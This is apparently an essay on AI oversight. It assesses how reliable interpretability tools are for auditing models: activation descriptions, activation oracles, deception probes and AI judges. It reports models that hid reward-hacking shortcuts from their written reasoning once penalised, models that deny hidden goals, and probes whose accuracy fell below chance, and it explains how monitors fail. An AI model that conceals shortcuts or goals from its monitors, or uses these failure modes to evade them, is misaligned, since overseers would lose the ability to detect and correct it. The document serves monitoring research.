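Tools that describe a model's activity in words are easier to understand than a numerical score, but their descriptions can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, an AI judge had to pick out the true account of a conversation from among similar false ones. Its results were scored on a scale where 0% matched its performance with shuffled evidence and 100% was perfect. The judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for another when it was given descriptions of the model's activity, compared with 92% to 100% when it was given the transcript itself.

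The descriptions were much better at showing which conversation they came from than at getting the details right. An overseer who recognises the subject of a description may therefore trust its details, which are unreliable.

The researchers also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which no one could tell from the transcript. A simple probe could detect this from the model's activity, but the descriptions of that activity never mentioned the hint.

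Overseers cannot judge the accuracy of a description of a model's internal activity by how well another model can rebuild the activity from it. Suppose the describing model always writes "doctor" when it should write "lawyer", and the reverse, and the rebuilding model has learned to swap them back. The reconstruction is as accurate as it would be if the words were correct, but the description misleads anyone who reads it. *On the Monitorability* proves a general version of this.

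A description can also contain facts that came from the describing model's own knowledge, as *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) notes. The paper proposes an evaluation that checks a description's claims against the source text. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) investigated whether methods that produce such descriptions reveal any privileged information at all.

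The confidence these tools report is little help in judging whether their readings are correct. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested whether four activation oracles could name a secret word from a model's activity. The oracles were right 17% to 65% of the time, but their numerical confidence ratings didn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In one pair of examples, an oracle gave a rating of 100% to both a correct answer and an incorrect one.

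Repeating the question worked much better. Torrielli and colleagues asked the same question twenty times and measured confidence as the share of replies that gave the most common answer. In the same pair of examples, this gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one. An agency can't do this with a human informant, because the informant remembers the previous answers.

Repeating a query reveals random error but not a consistent mistake. An oracle that gives the same wrong word twenty times looks completely reliable, so an auditor also needs cases with known answers. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five known secret words to tune their method, though real faults are more varied than single words.

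### Do explanations make people too trusting?

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants. Everyone received predictions from models that worked identically, but only some people could see how the model reached them. Those who saw the workings of a model with few inputs were better at anticipating its predictions. They were no better at following the model when they should have, and seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers thought information overload was the likely cause.

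More recent studies give mixed results. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts saw the concepts behind a model's predictions. Those who could only read the concepts agreed with the model 81% of the time, although it was right only about 70% of the time. Those who could correct the concepts agreed with the model 66% of the time before making corrections and more often afterward. They were also more accurate than the read-only group.

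*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, found that explanations citing specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But the review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which people took explanations as a general sign that the AI was competent. When the AI was wrong, they did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

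In another study, explanations made no clear difference. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gave about 200 participants an explanation of an AI system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a seven-point scale, and their reported reliance on the AI did not differ significantly either.

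Explanations therefore don't always make people overconfident. They seem to help most when people can check them against evidence or act on them. But these participants were deciding whether to use a model's advice. An auditor who suspects the model of hiding something may read its internals more critically, or may just find what they already suspected.

### What AI judges do with extra evidence

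The right information can greatly help AI overseers. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested how well AI judges found unsupported claims in other systems' outputs, with and without the source material. On one benchmark, where guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the best judge without the source scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775. With the source, a judge can check claims directly, much as an analyst can sometimes answer a question directly from an intercepted order.

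Internal readings are usually less direct. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) used a control similar to the fake readings proposed earlier. An AI auditor wrote reports on 60 policy passages, using different kinds of evidence. One version included readings from inside a second model that had processed the passage, and another included readings from a different passage. Reviewers scored the reports from 1 to 5.

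| Evidence | Average citations | Correctness | How well the passage supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected parts of the passage and notes | 3.87 | 4.68 | 4.52 |
| Internal readings | 10.13 | 4.60 | 3.25 |

With internal readings, the auditor's reports contained many more citations but were slightly less accurate. When the readings came from the wrong passage, its reports still averaged 9.65 citations. Of those 60 reports, 39 were mostly correct about the policy but relied on irrelevant internal evidence, and only 3 of the 39 warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who took citations as a sign of careful work would have been misled.

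The auditor was a small model, and the passage already contained the answer, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a stronger auditor would handle a model that was hiding something. Combining the readings with the notes produced the most useful reports, which scored 4.92 compared with 4.68 for the notes alone, but it also increased the misuse of evidence.

An AI judge can also fail to use information it already has. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) trained probes on the internal activity of 64 AI judges. On pairs of answers designed to mislead the judges, a probe agreed with human preferences more often than the judge's verdict did. The probes' advantage largely disappeared on tasks where judges followed a detailed marking scheme and superficial features were less misleading. A better procedure may sometimes fix a judge without anyone reading its internals.

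### Signals that stop tracking the truth

A source can be reliable when overseers test it and become unreliable later. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened to a model's written reasoning at Google. Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning as well as its answers. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

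*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The frequency of words about cheating fell by 61%, while features of the model's solutions associated with cheating rose by 26%. If those features tracked the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. An overseer counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a 10% drop, although the total had risen by 26%.

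In a similar run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small training run that was not part of any released model.

This result concerns written reasoning, which is an output, so it does not show that internal readings fail in the same way. It is one reason to want internal readings, because a probe might still detect a shortcut that the model no longer mentions. But if developers repeat the mistake by penalising the model whenever a probe detects deception, training may change the activity that the probe measures without making the model more honest.

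Probes can stop working even when nobody trains against them. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models in which the average AUC of probes on new subjects fell to 0.376 after training that did not target the probes. This is worse than chance (0.5), so the average probe tended to rank cases in the wrong order. Results varied widely between the models. Another study reported an AUC of 0.374 when a model was instructed to deceive.

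*The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that such results may reflect confusion about what a probe learned. If researchers train a probe only on a model that follows instructions to answer truthfully, "Paris" is both the true capital of France and the requested answer. The probe could have learned to recognise either, and researchers can't tell which from the training examples. If new instructions tell the model to answer "Lyon", a probe for truth should score that answer low, while a probe for the requested answer should score it high. On these new answers, the AUCs for detecting the true answer and the requested answer must add up to 1, so a score of 0.374 for truth is also a score of 0.626 for the requested answer. Researchers can find out which one the probe learned by testing cases in which the two answers differ.

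Anthropic expects internal readings to become more important despite these problems. Lindsey (2026) warns in *Interpretability team priorities update* that models' outputs and written reasoning may become less informative as more of their thinking happens internally. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors now use tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns more broadly that the strengths and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

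### Why an imperfect reading can still help

Supporters of internal monitoring can reply that a flag is useful for choosing which answers to review, even if it doesn't prove deception. In the earlier example, a reviewer who read the 1,089 flagged answers would find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, while one who read the same number at random would find about one. Probes also take far less compute to run than an AI monitor that reads every transcript, and Hollinsworth and colleagues recommend them for any potentially risky model.

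A second signal can make a flag much more informative. Suppose a monitor that reads the text catches 80% of deceptive answers, with false alarms on 5% of honest ones. Its likelihood ratio is 16. If its errors are independent of the probe's, an answer that both of them flag has a 59% chance of being deceptive:

$$\frac{1}{999}\times 90\times 16\approx 1.44,\qquad \frac{1.44}{1+1.44}\approx 59\%$$

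The two monitors' errors may not be independent, because the activity that the probe measures depends on the same text that the other monitor reads. Suppose the text monitor flags 80% of the deceptive answers that the probe flagged, but also 40% of the honest answers that the probe wrongly flagged. A flag from the text monitor then only doubles the odds of deception, and the chance that an answer flagged by both is deceptive is about 15%. An overseer who assumed the two signals were independent would be much too confident, like the radiologists who shared an X-ray with an AI model. But the overseer, unlike the radiologists, can run both monitors on answers known to be honest and count how often both flag the same one.

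A probe has the clearest chance of revealing something new when a model has a hidden goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues had two models deny the same goal, one falsely and one truthfully. Nobody could tell the denials apart by reading them, but a probe usually could. Comparing the probabilities that each model gave to admitting and denying that it had lied worked about as well. Across eight models with hidden goals, the median AUC was 91.3% for this comparison and 90.8% for one of the study's best probes. An auditor who can see the probabilities of a model's possible replies may not always need the rest of its internals.

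An unreliable reading can still be useful if it gives auditors something to check, as when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected use of Russian to its training data. A false lead wastes some time, but it need not affect the final conclusion.

### Scoring each verdict twice

To find out whether a reading helps, an overseer can record a probability before seeing it and another afterwards. The first has to be in writing, because people who have learned something are bad at reconstructing what they would have thought without it. If $p$ is the first probability, $q$ is the second and $y$ is 1 for a bad model and 0 for a good one, the average improvement in the Brier score is

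$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left[(p_i-y_i)^2-(q_i-y_i)^2\right]$$

The same records can show whether the overseer has become overconfident. Someone who gives a probability of $q$ expects a Brier score of $q(1-q)$. If the overseer's average score is much higher than the average expected score, the overseer is overconfident.

Suppose an auditor gives every model a 50% chance of being bad before seeing its internals. Afterwards, the auditor always says 10% or 90%, and is on the right side 70% of the time. The readings contain useful information, but the auditor's Brier score is 0.25 both before and after seeing them. The auditor expected 0.09, the score for being right 90% of the time. Saying 30% or 70% instead would have improved the score to 0.21. Scoring only the final verdicts would therefore make the readings look worthless, when the auditor was giving them too much weight.

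Judges should be assigned at random to see the internals or not, as in the proposed trial of classified files, and those who don't see them should spend the same time reconsidering the case. On live cases, judges without access can give an opinion that doesn't depend on the tool, and a disagreement can prompt a closer look. All the judges should write down their reasons before they meet, because people often fail to mention facts in discussion that only they know.

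Overseers may never learn the truth about a live case, so they can test judges by mixing in models with known faults and models they have good reason to think are clean, without telling the judges which are which. They need many clean cases to measure a low false-alarm rate. A probe that falsely flags 1% of clean cases has about a 5% chance of raising no alarms in 300 of them. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 clean cases with no alarms.

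Overseers should repeat these tests whenever developers retrain the model, and put the latest error rates beside each reading. Otherwise judges may keep trusting a probe because it worked well on an earlier version. Judges without access are useful here too, because a probe that has started to fail can't mislead them directly.
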